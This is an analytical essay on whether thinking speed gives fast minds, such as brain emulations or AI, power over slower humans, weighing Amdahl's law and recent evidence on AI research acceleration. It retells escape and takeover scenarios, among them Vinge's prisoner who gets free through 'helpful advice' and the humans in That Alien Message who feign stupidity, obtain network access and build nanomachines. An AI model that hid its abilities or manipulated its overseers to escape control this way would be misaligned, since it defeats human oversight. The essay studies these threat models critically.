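# Speed as a Source of Power: Fast Minds and Slower Humans

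## What it means for one mind to run faster than another

Human brains all run at roughly the same speed. Some people think faster than others, but the differences are small, and court deadlines, notice periods and election campaigns all depend on that. A mind running on a computer would not have to keep to the human pace. Since the early 1990s, writers on artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy have asked what would happen if some minds thought ten, a thousand or a million times faster than the people around them, and how much power that speed would give them over those people.

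### Two measures of time

The clearest case is an emulation (also called an "upload" or "em"), which is a computer model of one particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described how it might happen. Researchers would learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, then take one real brain apart, record the state of every unit and its connections, and run the complete model as software. They would not need to understand how the brain thinks. Hanson compares this to a programmer moving a program onto a new type of computer without knowing why the program works.

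An emulated person is a useful example because the hardware can change while the person stays the same. If the same software runs on a computer a thousand times faster, and the same inputs arrive a thousand times faster, the person has the same thoughts in the same order in a thousandth of the time.

Comparing such a mind with an ordinary person takes two measures of time. Calendar time is time as clocks measure it, and it is the same for everyone. Subjective time is the amount of thinking or experience a mind gets through, measured in the time a human brain would need for it. The speedup, written k, is the ratio between them:

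k = subjective time ÷ calendar time

A mind with k = 1,000 lives 1,000 subjective hours in one calendar hour. Subjective time here measures how much work a brain does, not how long the time feels. People in a dull meeting may feel that it drags, but in an hour their brains still do about an hour's worth of work. An AI system that does not copy a brain may do one task ten thousand times faster than a person and another task more slowly, so a value of k describes its speed at one task only.

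| Calendar time | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| 30 seconds (a human reply) | 5 minutes | 8.3 hours | 347 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 2.7 years | about 2,740 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

Whether speed helps a fast mind depends on what it is doing. A mind at k = 1,000 gets 2.7 years of thought out of a day spent working on a problem. But when it is waiting for a person to answer, each half-minute reply takes about eight hours of its time, so a chat with twenty such replies, ten minutes by the clock, takes it about a week.

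Much smaller differences in speed also add up. Kaj Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind only 10% faster than its rival gains more than a month of extra thinking each year. Sotala concludes that it would outcompete any mind with equal skills and resources, which seems too strong. Someone who works 44 hours a week does not reliably beat an equally able colleague who works 40, because luck easily outweighs a 10% difference. The speed advantage would have to be much larger to outweigh luck.

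The speedup also applies only to the mind, not to the world around it. To a fast upload, Hanson wrote, other computers would seem slower, the Earth would feel bigger because messages would seem to take longer to cross it, and interest rates would look smaller. Even the upload's own body would lag behind unless it shrank. Assuming very advanced nanotechnology, Hanson calculated that a mind running about 260 times faster than usual could have a matching body about 7 millimetres tall. Its brain would draw about 16 watts, enough to make it glow in air, and it might want an artificial sun that rose 260 times a day.

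### From Vinge to *The Age of Em*

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an influential early account of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Given some years, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. At that speed, ten years of the prisoner's scheming would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Hanson's essay followed in 1994 and asked, as an economist would, what would happen to wages, lending and ownership in a world of copied and accelerated people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "speed superintelligence" and discussed it alongside two other ways of surpassing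 human thought. Hanson wrote a book on the subject, *The Age of Em* (2016). Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who says he usually reacts to Hanson's research with "No way! Impossible!" and then thinks about it for years.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Speed superintelligence, the first and plainest of Bostrom's three forms, can do what a typical human mind can do, "but much faster", in the wording of EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*. Bostrom's simplest example is an emulation on fast hardware. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, which is about right, since eight hours times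 a million is 913 years. Bostrom exaggerates more when he says a dropped teacup would take several hours to reach the carpet. A cup falling from table height lands in about 0.4 seconds, which would be a little over an hour for an emulation at 10,000 times human speed.

A collective superintelligence gets its power from numbers. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system. Bostrom's earlier *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, partly because "the scientific community" is too slow for anyone to hold a real-time conversation with it.

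Quality superintelligence is the hardest kind to picture. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". In 1993, Vinge drew much the same distinction between "weak superhumanity", which is faster thinking, and "strong superhumanity", which requires more than a higher clock speed. He asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, run at very high speed, would add up to any human insight. Presumably it would not. Likewise, a fast emulation of an ordinary person would still have that person's blind spots, and there may be ideas that no human would reach in any number of subjective years.

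Bostrom allowed that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, for instance if fast researchers designed a cleverer successor. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 post from an online reading group on his book, he described the forms as differing in "direct reach" (the tasks each is good at now) but having the same "indirect reach".

### Why a thousand copies are not one fast mind

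Anyone who owns an emulation can run it faster or run more copies of it, and the two are easy to confuse. A thousand copies at human speed and one copy at k = 1,000 both get through a total of a thousand subjective hours per calendar hour, but they are good for quite different things.

One mind runs faster than another if it has greater serial speed, meaning it takes less time to complete a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. If a proof takes thirty days of thought and every lemma builds on the last, a thousand copies of a mind working in parallel will still need about thirty days, because none can start on a lemma until the previous one is proved. A single mind running 1,000 times as fast would finish in about 43 minutes.

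Most real work falls somewhere in between, and a formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the general case. If workers can share a fraction f of a job, then n workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/n)

If nine-tenths of a job can be shared (f = 0.9), a thousand workers finish only about 9.9 times sooner than one. No number of workers can reach a factor of 10, because adding workers doesn't shorten the remaining tenth. Sotala applies this rule, Amdahl's law, to processors. If anything, it overstates the speedup from copying a mind, since the copies would also have to spend time briefing one another. Sotala also cites the computer scientist John Gustafson's point that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems, in which the shareable part grows and the serial part does not. So extra copies may well be worth having, because they let a mind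 follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account, even though no single train of thought finishes sooner.

Firms and governments can get more done than one person, but they are slower than the people in them. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists aggregation first among the ways a group can outperform a person. A large accounting firm, for example, gets through more accounts than one accountant. *Superintelligence 5* observes that if someone steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can respond at once, but only at the speed of one employee, and that any cleverness the company contributes went into its procedures months or years earlier.

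*Superintelligence 5* comes close to saying that a fast mind can do everything a crowd can do, and more. A person at ten times normal speed finds a fact online ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. The fast mind can also imitate the crowd by doing its jobs one after another. The post offers one counterexample, that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches, but answers that a single fast system could vary its approach over time. That answer looks weak for an emulation of one particular person, because having more time to think doesn't make someone a different person.

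A second drawback, which the comparison leaves out, is that a fast mind ages more. A mind that does a thousand people's work in a calendar year lives through a thousand years, while a thousand copies would each age by one. Hanson thought that uploads might go mad, or slowly lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years. At k = 1,000,000, a thousand subjective years pass in under nine hours. Vinge also expected a weakly superhuman mind to burn out, but only after a few weeks of outside time, which is tens of thousands of subjective years at a millionfold speedup. Both figures are guesses. Hanson's remedy was to save backups at a younger age and restart from those, which keeps the mind fresh but loses whatever it has learned since.

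In the reading group's discussion, one participant reported evidence that adding scientists has done little to speed up science. Measured against four lists of significant advances, output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, about as much as the number of scientists had plausibly risen. The participant blamed organisation, because a field can absorb only so many papers, while others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. An unpublished count in a comment thread is thin evidence, but the explanation matters for speed. A single fast mind would avoid most of the problem if the cause is that scientists cannot keep up with one another's work, but would meet the same difficulty sooner if discoveries are simply getting harder.

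### What counts as power

Scholars define power in many ways, and the political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), expected them to keep fitting each definition to a particular research problem. The problem here is a conflict between fast and slow parties who want different things, so power means the ability to get outcomes that others would not have chosen.

The definition in terms of outcomes is close to two classic definitions of power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* quotes both. Dahl held that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B otherwise would not. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability of carrying out one's own will despite resistance. The definition in terms of outcomes is a little wider than Dahl's, because a slow party can lose without doing anything, as when somebody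 faster has already bought the house.

Power over others is narrower than the capacity to act, which philosophers call "power-to". An emulation that writes forty novels over a weekend has plenty of power-to but may have no power over anyone. If it spends the weekend buying all the water rights in a valley, it gains power over the people who live there.

Speed could bring power over others in three ways. A fast mind can deliberate longer. If both sides must decide by tomorrow morning, the faster one may have years to study the question. It may also bargain better, since it can work through every likely counter-offer before the other side has finished a sentence, though the wait is also longer for it. And it can act first. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to a signal, which is about four minutes for a mind at k = 1,000. The first two advantages depend on the quality of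 the thinking as well as its speed, but acting first can work even for a quite stupid system if its opponent is slow and the first move matters.

### Three views

People who accept these definitions still disagree about how much power speed would give. One view is that speed alone would be decisive, because a mind that could do centuries of thinking in each of its rivals' days would find a way around them. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that even small intellectual advantages can turn into large practical ones, using the Spanish conquistadors as its example. A second view is that the physical world sets the pace. Hanson gave an early form of this view when he predicted that great speed would at first not be worth the cost of the hardware, since most co-workers and most physical processes would still run at human speed. A third view,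 also present in Hanson's essay, is that law, trade and delegation could keep fast minds in check, because those who live, work and lend under shared institutions have little reason to revolt, just as short people have little reason to kill all the tall ones.

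## The case that speed alone would be decisive

Writers who think speed alone would be decisive tend to start with how slow people would look to a fast mind. In the teacup passage that Milan quotes, Bostrom imagines a friend who has dropped a cup slowly taking on the look of "a frozen oops". A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could meanwhile order another cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. But the cup still breaks because nothing in the passage lets the fast mind catch it, and the shop would presumably pack the replacement at its usual pace.

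Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point with a slow-motion video of a train arriving at a station, in which the passengers on the platform hardly move. Critch tells viewers that this is roughly how humans look to something 100 times faster. (Judging by the frame rates, the true figure is probably nearer 26, so people look almost still even at a smaller speed difference.) Because transistors switch about 10 million times faster than brain cells fire, Critch also asks people to imagine AI systems running for one calendar year, or 10 million subjective years, among humans who seem to them about as lively as plants or rocks. To such a system, a blink of a tenth of a second would seem to last more than eleven days.

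Critch tried the argument on about thirty people and showed half of them the video. Those who watched it spent longer thinking of their own ways for things to go wrong, which is some evidence that the comparison is persuasive, but not that it is accurate. The argument assumes that the machines act 10 million times faster as well as decide faster, but a faster chip does not make a crane swing faster. Comparing people to plants also leaves out that people build the machines and can decide which tools they may use.

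### *That Alien Message*

The most detailed version is a short story, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humans are the fast side. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as bits. The changes stop after a month and a half, when people have 4,194,304 bits. Ten years later a second message arrives, then a third. The messages are frames of something like a video, sent by beings in a universe with five dimensions of space who run our universe as a simulation.

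The humans have ten years to study each frame. They work out the aliens' physics and psychology, pretend to be stupid, and talk the aliens into giving them internet access. Then they break into laboratory computers and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials that arrive in the post. The vials produce tiny machines that build better machines, and the humans are free. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans, a speedup of about 61 billion.

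Yudkowsky, best known for his writing on the dangers of AI, argued that thinking can substitute for data. There is a limit to what anyone can learn from an observation, because one bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. He complains that people hear there is a limit and assume it is close to what humans manage. He claims that an ideal reasoner would have thought of general relativity, at least as one hypothesis, by the third webcam frame of a falling apple.

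Data plays a larger part than that in the story itself. Ten years' work on the first frame greatly narrowed the possibilities, but the world's scientists still had two leading theories. They needed the first 128 bits of the second frame, about two minutes of flickering, to rule one out, and the third frame forced a major revision of the other.

The humans in the story also have advantages other than speed. They are a whole civilisation, and they are cleverer than the aliens, whose Einsteins, Yudkowsky suggests, may be equal to our undergraduates. Thinking also can't have taken up most of the three alien days. At a speedup of 61 billion, the century that the humans spend on the aliens' version of protein folding lasts about a twentieth of an alien second. Winning the aliens' trust takes half an hour and learning their network protocols takes five minutes. Nearly all the rest must have been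 spent on slow downloads, laboratory work and the alien post.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument, without aliens, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare transistors with neurons and conclude that machines could do human-quality thinking at least 10,000 times faster than people. Ege Erdil rejects that kind of inference in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A review in The Spectator restates the book's claim as a thousand years of human thinking in a month and quotes the phrase "a civilization of immortal Einsteins".

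That phrase includes numbers, genius and freedom from death as well as speed. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* likewise describes fast minds that never sleep and can copy themselves and trade experiences. But it also argues that being strongly superior on "one or two dimensions" may be enough for a decisive advantage, and speed could be one of them. Its example of the conquistadors does little to support the case for speed, because they did not think faster than the Aztecs and they had steel, horses, smallpox and many thousands of local allies.

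### Four premises

Speed is decisive if it is enough by itself for a fast party to get its way against slower ones, whatever else they have. To reach that conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

1. Minds can run at a large speedup, k.
2. Extra thinking time yields much better decisions.
3. Better decisions yield results without long waits on slow processes.
4. Slower parties cannot bind the fast one beforehand.

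Suppose the first is false and k never gets far above 1. A mind at k = 2 has the equivalent of two days to prepare for tomorrow's meeting, which is useful, but a firm can already get a similar benefit by assigning a second person. The argument would then support only a conclusion about numbers. Whoever owns the hardware could still run a million copies and might control an enormous workforce, but no copy could finish a chain of thought or react to an event much sooner than a person.

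If long thinking adds little, fast minds will reach decisions of ordinary quality very quickly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter uses noughts and crosses as an extreme case in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). Perfect play is easy to find, so a player with a million years between moves could do no better than a careful child. Hutter adds that a tiny edge might still decide a close contest, as split seconds do in a race. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review of Bostrom's book by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects more generally to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power.

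In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Sotala accepts that prediction has real limits, since small errors grow and more computing cannot make up for missing measurements, but he sees no reason to think that people are close to those limits. He considers it plausible that AI systems could become dominant within days or weeks. If he is wrong and the second premise fails, a fast mind could still make a lot of money by finishing routine work sooner and moving first, but it would not outwit anyone.

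Defenders concede more on the third premise than on the others. On the book's website, *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* grants that minds a thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster. It compares this to a three-hour shopping trip, with two hours on horseback and one in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because the time in the shop stays the same.

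Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a fast mind can use some of its extra thought to need fewer slow tests. It may find the answer in old observations, or replace one slow, careful test with many quick, rough ones run in parallel. Instead of ordering drugs from a laboratory one at a time, it could order a single bacterium with the genes to make them all. It could also build a device that works under any of its ten best guesses, and skip testing which guess is right.

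The historical examples in *If Anyone Builds It* are mixed. The Human Genome Project did find better methods, but it finished two years early on a fifteen-year schedule, a saving of 13%. General relativity is a better example, though the book's dates are odd. *If Anyone Builds It* says the theory waited eight years for its test at the 1919 eclipse, without any harm to physics. Eight years earlier was 1911, when Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending of starlight. He corrected this in 1915 by working out the full theory, before anyone had managed to measure the bending. So thinking did replace a test in that case, though the thinker was one of the best physicists who ever lived and the problem had unusually simple laws.

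If the third premise holds only in part, the result may still be dramatic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of progress into years or months. That would strain every institution that works on an annual calendar. People would still have months or years to respond, unlike Yudkowsky's aliens.

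The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but it matters because slow parties can do their thinking in advance. For example, a time lock keeps a bank vault shut until nine in the morning, however fast a thief thinks. Defenders of the argument answer that such precautions work only if people know what to guard against and leave no gaps. In *That Alien Message*, the humans hide their cleverness so that the aliens never see a need for precautions. In Vinge's thought experiment, the masters have locked their prisoner in, but he gets out by giving them advice.

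But both escapes depend on the slow side's help, because the aliens grant the internet access and the masters choose to follow the advice. A firm rule against doing so would have ruined each plan, or at least forced the captives to find another. If people can make such rules and keep to them, a fast mind may still become rich and influential, but on terms that somebody else set in advance, and much of the power would lie with whoever set them.

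The second premise matters most, because the usual defences of the third and fourth rely on it. They assume that long thought can find a way round the experiment and a gap in the rule. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance and treated them as independent would put the chance of all four at 41%. Since the premises tend to be true or false together, that person's figure should be between 41% and 80%. But for the same reason, anyone who doubts that extra thinking time helps much should be very doubtful of the conclusion.

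### Fast compared with what?

Hutter uses "speed explosion" to mean a rapid increase in computing resources. He quotes a 1996 argument by Yudkowsky. If computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs, then each doubling halves the calendar time until the next. The doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many would take four years in total. Hutter thinks the laws of physics would probably prevent infinite speed, but that computers could get far faster before reaching those limits.

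Hutter then imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world. If the extra computing power speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants cannot detect the change unless they can observe the outside world, where everything would seem to slow down. Hutter notes that the people outside would look slower to them, but not dumber.

From the outside, the change would be obvious at first and then hard to follow. People could record the activity and replay it in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. Hutter suggests the activity might eventually look like random noise, partly because well-compressed data looks random to anyone who can't decode it.

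Speed therefore matters only relative to something else, such as a rival, a deadline or a falling cup. Two traders who both run at k = 1,000 have no speed advantage over each other. Hutter also separates the speed of a mind from the speed of its surroundings. If only the surroundings speed up, the mind gets more information but has less time to think about it. If only the mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it sees but gets less new information per subjective hour. A fast mind in a slow world would therefore make well-considered decisions based on what is, by its own standards, little new information.

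In Hutter's account, people outside the fast society are in most danger when it expands. In what he calls an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter becomes better and better computers. The minds inside can speed up enormously while outsiders watch safely, as if observing a black hole from a distance. In an outward explosion, the computers get no more efficient but take up more and more matter. Outsiders then have to compete for resources with minds that outclass them. They can probably only flee, which will not work for long.

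So even an enormous speedup gives fast minds no power over people who want nothing that the fast minds want. But Hutter also argues that competition would favour minds that try to gain as much computing power as they can, and a society of such minds would be unlikely to stay within the matter it started with.

### Isolation and waiting

One might object that great speed would be a burden. At k = 1,000,000, a mind would wait most of a subjective year for each human reply, and would seem to be alone among people who barely move.

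A fast mind could have company if other minds ran at the same speed. The humans in Yudkowsky's story have a planet of people to talk to while they wait for the aliens. Fast minds would have to live close together, though, because at k = 1,000,000 a subjective second lasts a millionth of a second, in which light travels only about 300 metres. They could talk normally within a building but not between continents.

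A fast mind could also slow down to talk with humans, since software can run below its top speed, but a human brain could not speed up a thousandfold to match it. Hutter thinks his insiders might talk to outsiders in slow motion, giving them information as fast as they could digest it. A mind that slowed down would lose ground to any fast rivals during the conversation, so it might do better to leave a slow copy to handle the talking.

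Fast minds can deal with a wait in other ways. Most of Yudkowsky's humans spend it frozen while a crew of nine keeps watch. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom suggests that a fast mind might cope partly by being very small or by living in a virtual world. It could also talk to more people. If it needs half a subjective minute to write a reply, at k = 1,000 it can answer a thousand people in the half minute one of them takes to respond.

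These remedies answer the objection as far as loneliness and boredom go, but they do not shorten the actual wait. Even if a mind sleeps through a month-long laboratory test and is not bothered by the delay, it still gets the result at the end of the month.

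## The case that the physical world sets the pace

People who hold the second view think that most valuable work includes waits like that one, and that these waits usually determine when the work finishes. A fast mind may have its idea within hours, but it still has to wait for the cells to grow.

### Thinkism

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made this objection on his blog, The Technium. He had read the essay *Why Work Toward the Singularity*, which said that even humans could probably get past certain difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think. Kelly called the belief behind this remark "thinkism", the idea that intelligence alone can solve problems.

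Kelly's main examples were cancer and ageing. He argued that nobody could find out how the human body works just by reading and thinking about all the existing scientific papers, because many of the necessary facts are not in them. He also argued that an AI could not produce a working fusion reactor within a day by thinking over every past fusion experiment. He hoped that AI would make discovery much faster, but he expected something like the defeat of ageing to need many generations of experiments on living organisms before anyone tried it on people.

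Kelly is surely right about facts that nobody has measured, but he underrates what can be learned from published research. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described changes in the blood of people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while a separate group described fish oil having roughly the opposite effects. Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later found that it helped some patients. A mind with time to read everything might find thousands of such connections. Still, Swanson's reading produced only a good guess, and it took a trial to test it.

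### Amdahl's law

How much the waiting matters depends on how much of it there is. The rule that limits a crowd of copies, Amdahl's law, also limits a single fast mind. Suppose a project takes a time T at human speed, and a share p of that time is thinking. The rest, 1 − p, is work that a faster mind cannot hurry. A mind with speedup k gets through the thinking in pT/k, but the slow part still takes (1 − p)T. The whole project then takes T × ((1 − p) + p/k), so it finishes sooner by a factor of

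1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

| Share of thinking (p) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 | Highest possible factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

A mind at k = 1,000 therefore only doubles the pace of a project that is half thinking. If a project is nine-tenths thinking and would take people ten years, the fast mind finishes the nine years of thought in a little over three days, then waits a year, or a thousand subjective years, for the physical work. Raising k to a million would save about three more days.

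The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another and that extra thought does not shorten the slow part. The first assumption is often roughly true, so most of the argument is about the second.

### Other limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, set out a fuller account in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), he compares intelligence to an air force's pilots. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps when everything else stays the same.

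*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator of the idea, lists the five limits in Amodei's essay. Experiments take real time. Some problems need data that nobody can produce immediately. Some systems are so complex that even a very good mind gains little from trying to predict them. People may resist a change, or the work may require them. Finally, physical laws make some things impossible. Amdahl's law covers the slow experiments well, but it understates the limits set by complexity and physical law, since a signal can't exceed the speed of light however long we wait.

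Amodei is nevertheless an optimist. He thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, a tenfold speedup. The AI he had in mind would run as millions of copies, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even at k = 100, Amdahl's law gives a tenfold speedup only if thinking takes up 91% of the time, which seems too high for a biology laboratory. Amodei must be counting on AI to shorten the experiments too. He does describe an AI that does everything a biologist does, including designing experiments, and he predicts that intelligence will gradually find ways around many of the other limits.

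Hanson applied similar reasoning to the whole economy and concluded that fast emulations would not by themselves raise growth much. The economy in *The Age of Em* doubles every month or so, but mostly because people can copy workers as fast as factories can build computers to run them. A factory manager sped up a thousandfold could plan the next shift more carefully, but the machines would take as long as before to make each chip.

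The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the delay after invention. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came only after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote, restates the thesis that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and any effect on society, and that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy the system. The two think this would hold even if AI learned to improve itself.

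This argument works well for hospitals and schools, which buy technology slowly and have good reasons to. It works less well for a fast mind acting for itself or a firm using its own system, because neither has to wait for customers. A trading firm, for example, can deploy a program the same afternoon it finishes writing it.

### Evidence from software

Programming is a good place to look for Amdahl's law because AI has made one stage of the work much faster and left others to people. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of their use of AI tools. It uses a matched event study, which compares people who adopt a tool with similar people who have not, before and after the change.

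Demirer and colleagues measured coding activity by counting commits, the separate changes that a programmer saves to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the gains shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers with AI tools produced 50% more projects but only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

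Amdahl's law can roughly reproduce these figures. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, coding would have been about 36% of the work. Infinitely fast coding would then increase the release rate by only 56%. The fit is only rough because more commits are not quite the same as faster coding, but 36% is believable for a job that also includes deciding what to build and checking that it works.

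However, most of the delay in this job comes from other people, such as the colleagues who review the code. Writing software doesn't involve waiting for cells to grow, so if AI systems took over the remaining human stages, p would rise towards 1. The flat usage figures may be harder to change, because people have limited time to use apps.

### Evidence from AI research

AI research also favours fast minds, because its experiments run on computers. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR placed the equivalent of two or three full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. The staff interviewed about fifteen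 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, based on a combined index of many benchmarks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) had not caused the speedup, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

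A doubling may sound modest for a field in which AI does so much of the work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it would take a much larger speedup of the researchers themselves. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra takes a range of two to three times.
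2. Better algorithms need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, progress rises with the square root of the work. A twofold to threefold gain then takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten.

Anthropic staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting each researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that hiring any number of people would have had the same effect. In this comparison, the researchers work as if they had k = 10, and the models improve twice as fast. Amdahl's law would give the same doubling if thinking made up 56% of the work.

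The two formulas agree here but give different results at higher speeds. Under Amdahl's law, if half the work is thinking, faster thought can at most double the overall pace. In Cotra's model, a thousandfold increase in researchers' work would make algorithms improve about 32 times faster, before accounting for easy discoveries running out, and further increases would keep raising the pace without limit. The formulas differ in how easily extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 when one input cannot replace another at all and 1 in Cotra's model. Any value below 1 implies a ceiling. Demirer and colleagues estimated a value of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software, which is much closer to Amdahl's law, but nobody knows whether the value is the same for thought and experiments in AI research.

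Thomas Kwa, also at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though the figure does not imply eight times as much research. Other people at METR disagree. If tasks other than coding had taken half of everyone's time and were a strict bottleneck, code output could not have more than doubled. So either the bottleneck was not strict or those other tasks got faster too. A reader discussing Kwa's post suggested that easier coding may let people test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

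Google DeepMind came to a different conclusion about its own research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, lists as its first two findings that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while humans remain involved. Amdahl's law predicts this result when the automated parts are a small share of the whole. But on November 29, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements could be true, because a lab can release models more often without improving them faster over the year, or the situation may have changed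 between October and November.

On balance, METR's estimate is good evidence that AI can speed up research at one leading lab, probably by roughly a factor of two. It is weaker evidence about what would stop a further speedup. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The same amount of AI help should produce a smaller speedup in fields that depend on physical work, such as experimenting on mice or building bridges.

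### Ways round the wait

Defenders of fast minds say that a clever enough mind would not accept the slow part as it is. If it can make that part shorter by a factor c, the formula becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p)/c + p/k)

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, a mind at k = 1,000 finishes about twice as fast when the other half stays the same. If it also makes that other half ten times shorter, it finishes nearly 20 times as fast. So once a mind is fast, its best use of extra thought is to find ways to shorten the slow part.

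One way a fast mind could spend less time waiting on the physical world is to choose better experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this argument, and choosing better experiments would probably help a lot in fields where researchers run many tests that teach them little. But it would reduce the number of tests more than the length of each one. To learn whether a drug keeps people alive for ten years, someone has to wait ten years or trust a quicker sign, which can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which seemed likely to save lives. A large trial then found that patients who took them were more likely to die.

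Simulation can replace some experiments, but only where somebody already knows enough to write the simulation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shape of a protein in minutes, while laboratory work may take months or years, but it was trained on well over 100,000 structures that experimenters had spent decades working out. Simulations also take calendar time. A mind at k = 1,000 waits 2.7 subjective years for a day's run on a supercomputer, so the run belongs in the slow part of the formula unless the supercomputer gets faster too.

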